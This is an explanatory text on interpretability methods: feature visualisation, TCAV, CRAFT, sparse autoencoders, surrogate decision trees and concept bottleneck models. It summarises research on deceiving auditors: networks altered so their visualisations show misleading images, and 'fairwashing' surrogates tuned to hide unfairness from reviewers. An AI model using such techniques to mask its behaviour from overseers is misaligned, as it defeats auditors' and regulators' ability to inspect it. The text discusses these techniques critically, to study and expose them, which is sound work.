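Feature visualisation, which dates from 2009, produces an image that strongly activates a unit. It starts with random noise, uses the gradient to find how each pixel should change to raise the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats. For the "feather" logit, the result may be full of feathery textures. The image doesn't depend on any one photograph, so it looks like a global explanation.

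To find out whether such images can mislead, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a donut. They took a feather unit $F$ and a donut unit $D$ from a trained network and added a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The new unit $A$ in effect computes

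$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1 - E)),$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During visualisation, $E = 0$, so $A$ equals $D$ and the procedure draws a donut. The classifier's job is easy because the image looks artificial at every step, from the first noise to the final picture.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image network, and gave each class the visualisation of a different class. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needs no added classifier. Visualisations activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added filters that activate only above the level that any training photograph produces. All 512 units in one layer of another network then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's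 accuracy didn't change.

Only someone with access to the network could do this, for example a company hiding a model's behavior from a regulator. But ordinary networks might also process visualisations differently from photographs, even if nobody intends it. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unaltered Inception-V1 by comparing, in each layer, the activations caused by a class's visualisation with those caused by photographs of the class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means the activations for a "cat" visualisation were no more like those for a cat photograph than the activations for a pizza photograph were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

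This scale may be a little harsh, because photographs of different things share lighting and backgrounds that synthetic images lack. A visualisation could therefore contain real cat features and still score near 0. Comparing the visualisations with photographs of other classes would help to separate the effect of being synthetic from the effect of lacking cat features. Even so, researchers believe that some middle layers respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should resemble photographs of cats in those layers.

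There is also a mathematical reason for caution, because a function's maximum is a poor guide to its other values. Suppose two functions rise steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$. One reaches 0.9 by $x = 0.1$ and then climbs slowly, while the other stays below 0.1 until $x = 0.9$ and then climbs sharply. They have the same maximum in the same place, but at $x = 0.5$ their values are about 0.94 and 0.06. Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version for neural networks: someone who knows only the highest and lowest points of a unit's response cannot guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than the value halfway between them. This is a worst-case result, and they still consider visualisations useful for suggesting ideas, which other methods should then test.

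### Testing a concept that somebody has chosen

Been Kim and colleagues introduced a more direct test in 2018, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The developer chooses a concept, such as water, collects photographs with and without it, and records one layer's activations for each photograph. The developer then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's weights form a vector $v$, which serves as the direction of "water" in that layer.

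Next, the developer takes photographs of ships and computes the gradient of the "ship" logit with respect to the layer's activations. Multiplying the gradient by $v$ gives the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move slightly in the water direction. The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which this rate is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of inputs } x \text{ with } \nabla g(f(x))^\top v > 0}{\text{number of inputs}},$$

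where $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations and $g$ for the rest of the network, up to the logit.

The TCAV score counts how often the rate is positive and ignores its size. Suppose that in ten ship photographs the rate for "water" is +0.01 nine times and −0.01 once, while the rate for "mast" is +5 three times and −0.01 seven times. Water scores 0.9 and mast 0.3, although the average rate is 0.008 for water and about 1.5 for mast. A developer who ranked concepts by TCAV would put water first, although its effect is negligible, and could overlook mast, which has a large effect in three of the ten photographs.

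The choice of layer also affects the score. Many image networks apply only an average over positions and a weighted sum after the last convolutional layer. The gradient at that layer is then the same for every photograph, so almost any direction scores exactly 0 or 1, even one picked at random. Earlier layers give more varied scores, but the linear classifier may separate the concept less well there. Position can matter too, because a convolutional layer has separate activations for each part of the image. If all the example photographs show water at the bottom, the vector may represent water only in that position.

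A single direction can also capture several concepts at once. Suppose a network classifies faces using makeup alone, so its gradient always points in the makeup direction. If arched eyebrows often accompany makeup in the example photographs, the eyebrow direction will partly overlap with the makeup direction. Even a slight overlap makes the rate of change along the eyebrow direction positive for every face, so arched eyebrows score 1 although the network doesn't use them.

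Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, found a case that may have this cause. They trained a network to classify photographs of celebrities as "attractive" or not, using labels from a public dataset. They computed TCAV scores for women whom the network had classified as not attractive. They also used an image generator to change one feature at a time and measured how often the classification became "attractive", which they call the probability of sufficiency. The sufficiency figures cover only young women, so the two measures apply to slightly different groups.

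| Change to the face | TCAV score | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.995 | 0.034 |
| Remove bushy eyebrows | 0.835 | 0.000 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.745 | 0.574 |
| Add a pointy nose | 0.660 | 0.350 |
| Add a smile | 0.642 | 0.242 |
| Add bushy eyebrows | 0.182 | 0.177 |

Arched eyebrows have the highest TCAV score but almost never change the classification. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV direction picked up correlated concepts, whereas the generator was supposed to change only the eyebrows. However, the two measures could differ even with a direction that captured only arched eyebrows, because a small step along it might raise the logit for nearly every woman but never by enough to change the classification. TCAV is therefore not a reliable guide to what would change the classification.

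### Finding concepts in the activations

TCAV tests only the concepts that somebody thinks of, and few people would have thought to test for a source tag in horse photographs. CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, instead extracts concepts from the activations for one class. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, write as

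$$A \approx U W^\top.$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations for one image or piece of an image. Each column of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each concept is present in each row. No entry of $U$ or $W$ may be negative, so concepts can only add to one another. For example, suppose three pieces of ship photographs have the activations (2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (4, 2, 3). Two concepts, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3), reproduce them exactly. The first piece contains only the first concept, the second piece contains only the second concept, and the third piece contains two units of the first concept and one of the second. A person then names each concept by looking at the pieces where it is strongest.

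CRAFT finds separate concepts for each class. Sparse autoencoders, the small networks behind the language-model features in the SHAP experiment described earlier, usually learn one dictionary for all classes, so a "wheel" entry can serve both buses and bicycles. They rest on the idea that a network represents more concepts than a layer has units, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. For an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

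$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder produces the strengths $z$, most of which are zero because of the function $\sigma$ and a penalty or limit during training. The columns of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary entries, and there are often tens of thousands of them. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping $z$ sparse, and it does not use the classifier's output.

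### Three places where faithfulness can fail

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaCT* that a network doesn't use the concepts extracted by a method like CRAFT to compute its predictions. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much each concept matters and where it appears in the image, and either estimate can be wrong. *FaCT* addresses this by building the concepts into the network's computation.

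An extracted concept may play no part in the network's decision. Madsen and colleagues make this point about probes, such as the linear classifier that TCAV trains. A probe can show that the activations contain information about water, but the later layers may not use it. Probes can even recover information accurately from randomised representations. Factorisation only approximates the activations, so it may leave out something the classifier needs. When Akash and colleagues fed activations rebuilt from CRAFT's concepts into the rest of the network, the predicted class stayed the same for 97.6% of ImageNet photographs and 94.7% of photographs of places. This suggests that the concepts together keep most of what the classifier needs, but it doesn't show that any single concept matters.

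The estimate of a concept's importance may also be wrong. Some methods, such as TCAV, use a gradient. Others use Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each concept when the strengths of all the concepts vary. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared such estimates in their own network, where they could also calculate each concept's exact contribution. They removed concepts from most to least important according to each measure and recorded how fast the logit fell. It fell much faster when they used the exact contributions, especially for concepts from early layers, which shows that the estimates had put some concepts in the wrong order.

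Finally, the picture of a concept may mislead. CRAFT illustrates a concept with image crops or by stretching a small grid of concept strengths over the photograph, much as Grad-CAM does. But the activation at one grid position can depend on pixels well outside the matching square. Even if the picture marks an important region, the concept may not be what makes that region important.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a network to recognise aircraft models, and a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the network's final stage. Blurring the image regions where selected dictionary entries were active reduced the evidence for the predicted class more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the entries themselves had a much smaller effect and changed no final predictions. Blurring the region around an engine, for example, removes all the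 detail there, including detail that other entries represent. The selected entries therefore showed where useful evidence was, but each represented at most a small part of it.

### Random dictionaries and what they match

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it reproduces activations and how easily people or language models can describe its dictionary entries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores show that the dictionary contains the network's own concepts.

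They began with artificial 100-dimensional activations, each made by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions. The autoencoders had dictionaries of the right size and used the right number of entries. When all the directions were equally common, one standard type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in its dictionary. With so many directions in only 100 dimensions, very different sets of them can add up to nearly the same vector. Another type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. They mainly found the most common directions.

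Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random versions. In the first, the dictionary entries kept their random starting directions. In the second, the entries could move only a limited distance from their starting directions. In the third, the encoder's weights were random, so chance largely determined which texts activated each entry. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

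| Version | Variance explained | Recognising a topic from one entry | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Entries near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Entries fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the editing test, the researchers might try to change which country a model places Paris in by transferring some of the strengths $z$ from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Entries that had barely moved from random directions worked as well for these edits as fully trained ones.

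A language model also described what activated each entry, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether new texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained version and 88% for the version with entries near their random start. However, the encoder determines which texts activate an entry, and it was free to learn in both versions, so the similar scores don't show that random entries are as easy to describe as learned ones. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the entries scored above 70%.

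No partly random autoencoder matched the fully trained one on every test. Across all the models and layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on recognising topics and 20 of 30 on editing facts. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgement of sparse autoencoders. A good score is weak evidence when a partly random autoencoder gets nearly the same one.

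Others had found something similar by randomising the language model instead of the autoencoder. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, reported that autoencoders trained on random networks often got similar scores to those trained on real ones. According to a commenter on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen and other researchers accepted an earlier version of that result but thought the automatic method of describing entries explained part of it. The commenter thought that autoencoders partly learn patterns in the data, which would be there whether or not the network had learned anything.

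Madsen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this work. They argue that because autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different entries, the resulting explanations aren't uniquely grounded in what the network learned. They build a competing kind of model, but the objection matters for global explanations, since two training runs could produce different lists of concepts for the class "ship".

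Most of this evidence comes from language models. Korznikov and colleagues also looked at images that activated trained and random autoencoders in CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Some of the trained autoencoders' entries showed clearer concepts in two of the four layers, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous. Testing image autoencoders more rigorously requires photographs with known concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes one realistic collection of bird images with controlled changes, but its makers designed it for a different kind of model.

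### Choosing the names first

A person usually has to name the concepts that CRAFT or an autoencoder finds. Akash and colleagues' Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD) starts with the names and leaves the classifier unchanged. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. LAD then draws a small red circle at each position of a grid on the image, and CLIP measures how well each circled image matches each phrase.

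These measurements form a matrix $S$, which replaces $U$ in the factorisation. LAD keeps $S$ fixed and finds the non-negative $W$ that makes $S W^\top$ as close as possible to the network's activations. This links each column of $W$ to a phrase. To explain a new photograph, LAD keeps $W$ fixed and calculates how strongly each concept must be present at each position to reproduce the activations.

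Akash and colleagues tested whether the most important concepts are enough to restore the prediction (insertion) and whether removing them destroys it (deletion). Higher scores are better on both tests. ICE is an older factorisation method, and FACE, from 2025, is also designed to preserve the classifier's outputs when it chooses concepts.

| Method | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | Places, insertion | Places, deletion |
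|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

LAD did best on insertion and FACE did best on deletion. Akash and colleagues think FACE does better on deletion because it can use directions that affect the classifier's output but have no name. On photographs of diseased retinas, though, LAD led on deletion by 0.954 to 0.863, and all four methods scored 0.980 on insertion.

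When the researchers let the method learn the strengths instead of taking them from CLIP, the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the phrases help the method find directions that matter to the classifier. But CRAFT also learns its strengths, and it scored 0.808, so much of the drop may be due to the particular version they used for comparison.

Neither test checks the names, so swapping the names "pointy ears" and "green eyes" would leave both scores the same. The phrases also limit what LAD can report. A language model asked to describe horses would be unlikely to propose "source tag in the corner". LAD has no category for evidence that fits none of its phrases, so it would have to attribute the tag's activations to some other phrase or fail to reproduce them.

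The percentages LAD displays beside the concepts also need careful reading, because they are shares of the reconstructed activations, not of the logit. Suppose "crowd" contributes (3, 0) to the activations and "ball" contributes (0, 1), and the classifier multiplies the two activations by 0 and 2. LAD would show 75% for "crowd" and 25% for "ball", although the whole logit of 2 comes from "ball".

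### The probability that a concept is enough

Bjøru and colleagues avoid concept directions altogether by changing the photograph. They need a generator that can redraw a face with different features, and a causal model of how the features influence one another in the world. For example, making someone older also makes gray hair more likely. For a photograph $x$ that the classifier labelled $\hat y$, the local explanation is the probability

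$$P\big(\hat y_{\text{do}(z = z')} = \hat y' \mid x, \hat y\big),$$

which is the probability that the label would have been $\hat y'$ if concept $z$ had had the value $z'$. The global explanation averages this over all photographs that share the original label and concept value.

In one example, a classifier labelled a woman "young". Redrawing her as old without gray hair or glasses didn't change the label, but adding gray hair, glasses or both to the older face did. According to the causal model, there was a 12.1% chance that being old would have given her gray hair or glasses, so the probability of sufficiency was 0.121. It would have been 0 if the researchers had treated the features as independent.

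In the global results, giving gray hair to people the classifier labelled young changed the label with probability 0.318, while giving them glasses changed it with probability 0.002. The probability for gray hair was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women, a difference worth investigating when checking the classifier for bias.

These numbers depend on the generator and the causal model as well as the classifier. Bjøru and colleagues admit that their generator drew gray hair rather badly, which may have affected some labels. It also represented age only as "young" or "old", so when it changed another feature, it could also make a person near the boundary look younger or older. The explanation would then attribute the effect to the wrong feature.

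The causal model matters most for features that influence others. For young women without makeup whom the other classifier had labelled not attractive, adding makeup changed the label with probability 0.410 if the makeup could also affect the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and 0.353 if it could not. Both figures may be correct, since they are for different changes.

### Changing the concept and measuring the effect

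Concept explanations need the same test as heat maps, which is to predict the effect of a change, make the change, and compare the result with the prediction. Suppose the developer finds a "water" concept whose strength in a ship photograph is 2, and according to the explanation, each unit of strength adds 1.5 to the "ship" logit. Removing the concept should then lower the logit by 3.

The developer can first subtract the concept from the activations and run the rest of the network. As before, the altered activations should stay within the range that ordinary photographs produce, and random changes of the same size should lower the logit by much less than 3.

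If only an average and a weighted sum follow the layer, arithmetic gives the exact effect of the subtraction, so the prediction will be right. This confirms the size of the effect, but doesn't show that the concept represents water. To test that, the developer also needs to replace the water in the photograph, for example with sand, and measure both the strength of the concept and the logit.

If the strength falls to zero and the logit falls by about 3, both the number and the name have passed the test. If the logit falls by 3 but the strength hardly changes, the network uses the water, but the concept represents something else. If the strength falls to zero and the logit falls by much more than 3, the network probably also detects water through other directions. The developer should then test those directions together.

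## Replacing the classifier with a simpler model

One can fit a small model to a network's outputs and read that model instead of looking for concepts inside the network. For example, a bank might fit a decision tree with ten questions to a neural network that decides on loans. Such a surrogate provides more information than the feature sets in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, because it gives a label for every input and so shows how the features combine. But what a reader learns from the surrogate applies to the classifier only where the two behave alike.

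### Extracting a decision tree by querying the network

An ordinary tree-building algorithm divides the training data at every question, so the questions near the bottom of the tree are chosen using very few examples. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) avoids this with an algorithm called TREPAN, which can generate new inputs and get their labels from the network.

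1. Run the network on its training examples and replace their true labels with the network's outputs.
2. Choose the endpoint of the tree where another question could do most good. Its priority is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those that the tree labels differently from the network.
3. Generate extra inputs that would reach this endpoint, drawing each feature at random from its distribution in the training data, and label them with the network.
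4. Add the question that best separates the network's classes. It may combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three symptoms".
5. Stop dividing an endpoint once nearly all its inputs get the same label, and stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

Suppose 40% of inputs reach one endpoint, where the tree mispredicts the network's output 5% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it does so 40% of the time. Their priorities are 0.02 and 0.04, so TREPAN works on the second endpoint first.

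Craven and Shavlik allowed each tree at most 15 questions and considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. On four datasets, the trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. The extracted trees were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data. For heart disease, the network classified about 84.5% of patients correctly, the extracted tree about 81.8%, and the directly trained tree about 71.0%.

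Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it can generate patients who could not exist, such as a pregnant man. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training data, so the new inputs come from clusters that resemble real cases. They also sample directly from the region of inputs that leads to each endpoint of the tree. An older method samples from everywhere and discards inputs outside that region, which leaves few for the deeper questions. When they extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model, pairs of trees shared an average of 67% of their questions, compared with 25% for the older method.

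Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the one their procedure would build from unlimited data. This makes the tree stable, but even the tree built from unlimited data may differ from the classifier. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) uses learning theory to estimate how many examples and questions a tree needs for a probabilistic guarantee, and applies the method to classifiers built on the language model BERT.

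### What fidelity leaves out

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same label as the classifier. Even at 95% fidelity, the surrogate misdescribes 500 out of 10,000 loan decisions.

Those 500 applicants may be concentrated in one group. Suppose 1,000 of the applicants are self-employed, and the surrogate differs from the classifier on 410 of them and on 90 of the other 9,000. Fidelity is 59% for the self-employed and 99% for everyone else. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar gap for a network that predicts California house prices. A linear surrogate reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs for areas with middle incomes, but only 29% for the poorest tenth. Eshbaugh had trained the network only on the middle 80% of areas by income, so the training data included none of the poorest areas.

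A high fidelity score may also be easy to get. If the classifier refuses 95% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everyone has 95% fidelity but disagrees with the classifier on every approval. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that fidelity can be computed separately for each class when the data are unbalanced.

High accuracy also inflates fidelity, because two models that are usually right usually agree. With two classes, two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will agree on 82% of inputs. *NN2Rules* (2022) therefore also measures fidelity on only the test inputs that the network gets wrong. If the bank's network makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, all 500 disagreements could be on those mistakes. The surrogate would then reproduce only half of the mistakes a developer wants to understand.

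Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found the same inflation when one language model stands in for another. Researchers often study open models in the hope that the findings carry over to closed ones. Chlenski and colleagues gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short texts, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how each model's preference for "yes" changed. For a typical pair, one model's preferences accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the corresponding figure for deletion effects was only 45%. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the agreement on preferences was 66% overall, but 42% and 35% when the questions were split by correct answer, so much of the agreement came from both models answering correctly. On questions that both models answered correctly, however, the deletion effects agreed better than the preferences did.

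### Perfect agreement through a different feature

A surrogate may use different features from the classifier, as Rudin warned in the case of COMPAS, even if its fidelity on the test data is 100%. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that are always equal in the data. The classifier outputs 1 when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the surrogate outputs 1 when $x_1 \ge 0$. They agree on every case in the data, although $x_2$ might be a feature the law forbids using and $x_1$ a harmless one.

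The input (1, −1) would reveal the difference, but no test set from the same source contains it. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it would produce such inputs. Though unrealistic, they can reveal differences that a test set would miss. It makes sense to measure fidelity on both kinds of input and report the two figures separately.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether people would be misled. They built a bail classifier from readable rules that used race and gender but ignored the features that law students had rated most relevant, earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They fitted three surrogates to it and showed each of 41 law students either the classifier's own rules or one of the surrogates. The students said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

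| Rules shown | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the relevant features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the relevant features | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students per row, the percentages are rough, but the contrast is too large to explain by chance. The students had also read a warning that the rules showed only correlations. Of six other students who could explore different explanations, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, only one trusted the model.

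### Surrogates chosen to look fair

A company could produce a misleading surrogate on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote an algorithm that searches for lists of if-then rules with a low value of

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K.$$

Disagreement is the share of people whom the rules label differently from the classifier. Unfairness is the difference in the rate of positive labels between two groups, and $K$ is the number of rules. Raising $\beta$ makes the surrogate look fairer and usually lowers its fidelity.

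They tried this on a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its rates of positive labels for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The best surrogate had a gap of 5.8 points and a fidelity of 90.8%, and gender fell from second place to last in an audit tool's ranking of feature importance. On data about rearrest, the gap between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%, which should make an auditor suspicious.

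High fidelity does little to prevent a surrogate from hiding a gap between groups. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women, changing 360 labels in one group can reduce a gap from 13 points to 5.8. A surrogate with 90.8% fidelity can differ from the classifier on 920 people, which is more than enough to remove the 13-point gap entirely. Even at 95% fidelity, the 500 disagreements could hide a gap of 10 points.

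Surrogates that make an unfair classifier look fair will be hard to detect in practice. Those in the 2019 experiments matched the classifier's decisions slightly less well for new people than for the people they were made for, which suggested a way to detect them. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such surrogates can also be used to rationalise later decisions, and even those of other classifiers. They propose computing the range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates. If the range is wide, no single surrogate can establish whether the classifier is fair. An auditor who can run the classifier doesn't need a surrogate for this question, because the classifier's outputs show the rate for each group.

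### Agreement that ends with familiar data

People often want an explanation so they can predict what a network will do in new situations, but an explanation's fidelity on familiar data can be a poor guide to its fidelity on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured this by simplifying part of a network and comparing the simplified version with the original.

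Friedman and colleagues first trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the matching opening one, which it does by comparing lists of 32 numbers, one for each earlier position. They simplified the network by keeping only the four directions along which these lists varied most in a sample of training sequences. On arrangements of brackets like those in training, the simplified and original networks made the same prediction almost 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified version often differed from it, so anyone who had studied the simplified version would have wrongly expected the original to fail.

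Another simplification made the network attend to a single earlier bracket. It matched the original well on new arrangements, but when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, it erred in the other direction and did slightly better than the original.

The gap also appeared in networks that complete computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained these networks on Java and simplified one component at a time. For words that had already occurred in the code, simplifying one particular component reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and standard keywords, and there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code. The networks were all small, and simplifying several components together might have larger effects.

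One likely reason is that the directions that vary most aren't always the ones a network needs for harder inputs. In a small network described in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), keeping two directions was enough to recognise an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

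Fitting a decision tree to a network's outputs on familiar inputs does not ensure that the tree matches the network on other inputs. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a single global surrogate can hide differences in the classifier's behavior between regions of the input space, and recommends marking the regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

### Rudin's argument for starting with a readable model

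Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere and that a reader cannot tell where. This objection applies most directly to surrogates. A surrogate with 90% fidelity disagrees with the classifier on 10% of inputs, and someone who doesn't know which ones has reason to doubt every explanation. Whoever maintains the system must also debug two models instead of one.

The claim that we can't know which 10% is too strong, because we can run both models on any given applicant and see whether their outputs agree. But this doesn't show whether they agree for the same reasons, so that part of the objection still holds.

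Rudin would instead train a readable model from the start, choosing the one that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus $\lambda$ times its size. If size is the number of rules and $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the errors by at least 1% of the training cases. One could fit a surrogate with the same formula by replacing the true labels with the classifier's outputs. A readable model trained on the true labels replaces the classifier and is its own explanation, so the remaining dispute is about how much accuracy is lost.

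Craven and Shavlik's heart disease result seems to count against Rudin, since the tree extracted from the network beat the tree trained on the data by more than ten points. Eshbaugh found the reverse with linear models of medical insurance costs. A linear model fitted to the network's outputs explained 92% of their variation but only 67% of the variation in real costs, while a linear model trained on the real costs explained 78%. The fitting methods may explain the difference. Standard software finds the best linear model for the data directly, but older tree algorithms choose one question at a time and can miss better trees, so the network's extra labels help them.

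Rudin blames such step-by-step algorithms for the poor performance of many readable models. The CORELS algorithm instead finds the best possible list of rules, and it took under a minute to produce the three-rule list that matched COMPAS's accuracy. If an extracted tree is accurate enough, the bank can replace the network with it, which is close to what Rudin recommends.

Models that need fewer entries also give people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms, which have 130 or more entries, will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin suggests that the law might forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

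### Many models that fit equally well

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, in the sense that their error is at most some small amount $\epsilon$ above the lowest achievable. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If there are many such models and they differ widely, some may be simple enough to read. The three-rule list, which predicts about as well as COMPAS, is an example.

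The bail surrogates are another example, since all three imitated the same classifier almost perfectly using different features. When many models fit about equally well, it is easier to find a readable one, but also a misleading surrogate.

However, having many good models doesn't guarantee that any of them is readable. Reordering ten units in a network's hidden layer gives more than 3.6 million networks that compute the same function, and none is simpler than the original. The argument holds only if the good models compute different functions, and even then a task may be so complicated that every accurate model is large.

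Equally accurate models can also make different decisions about the same person. Two models that are each right about 90% of 10,000 applicants may disagree on as many as 2,000. A bank that switches to a readable model can explain its future decisions, but applicants the old network refused still need an explanation of that network.

### Tables, images and imperfect summaries

The case for readable models is strongest when the data is a table of meaningful features. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* reports that leading scholars think opaque models are probably no more accurate than readable ones on the data lenders mostly use. It lists several types of readable model that lenders could use, including sparse decision trees and models whose score can only rise as a given feature rises.

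Photographs are harder to classify with a short decision tree, because the tree needs informative features that people can understand. A question such as "is pixel 4,017 brighter than 0.3?" is meaningless to a person, and no short list of such questions will recognise a ship. Rudin thinks developers can still build some forms of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy. Unlike a three-rule list, the result is still a deep network, and parts of it may stay unreadable.

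The evidence from text is mildly encouraging. Madsen and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to route its predictions through named concepts, and it came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also found that the loss in performance from adding concepts stayed small and fixed as they trained with more computation. This suggests that the loss need not grow with a model's size, though the remaining 10% gap means the result doesn't show that the loss is zero.

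An imperfect explanation can be useful in the meantime. Rudin describes a network that read chest X-rays partly by the word "portable" printed on the image, which indicated the type of machine, and concedes that explaining even an opaque model would have revealed this. Bastani and colleagues read the tree extracted from their diabetes model and found that the model had treated a correlation as causal, which a physician confirmed.

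In both cases, the explanation only has to suggest what to check. If "portable" appears in an explanation, a developer can erase the word from the images and rerun the network, and the result is valid whether or not the explanation was faithful. An auditor who notices that gender is missing from a surrogate has much less evidence, and still has to test whether the classifier itself uses gender or other features that could act as proxies for it.

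## Classifiers that decide through named concepts

Short lists of rules can work on tables because the columns have meanings. Photographs have no such columns, but a network can learn to produce them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built classifiers with two parts. One part scores the input on a list of concepts that people named in advance, and the other predicts the class from those scores alone. TCAV and CRAFT look for concepts in a network that is already trained, and the network may not use the concepts they find. By contrast, a concept bottleneck model has to use its concept scores for every prediction.

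### From concepts to a class

Call the concept part $g$ and the class part $f$, so that the prediction for an input $x$ is $f(g(x))$. Each training example needs a class label $y$ and a label $c_j$ for every concept $j$. Training can then minimise two losses together:

$$L = L_{\text{class}}\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big).$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong classes, $L_{\text{concept}}$ penalises wrong concept scores, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept loss. A developer can turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and adding the concept loss.

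Suppose a ship classifier has three concepts, each with a score from 0 to 1, and $f$ is a weighted sum:

$$\text{ship logit} = 4 \cdot \text{hull} + 1 \cdot \text{water} - 3 \cdot \text{wheels} - 2.$$

The weights are the global explanation, and the developer can apparently use them to answer the earlier question about water. Water alone gives a logit of −1, so it can never produce the label "ship", while a hull alone gives +2.

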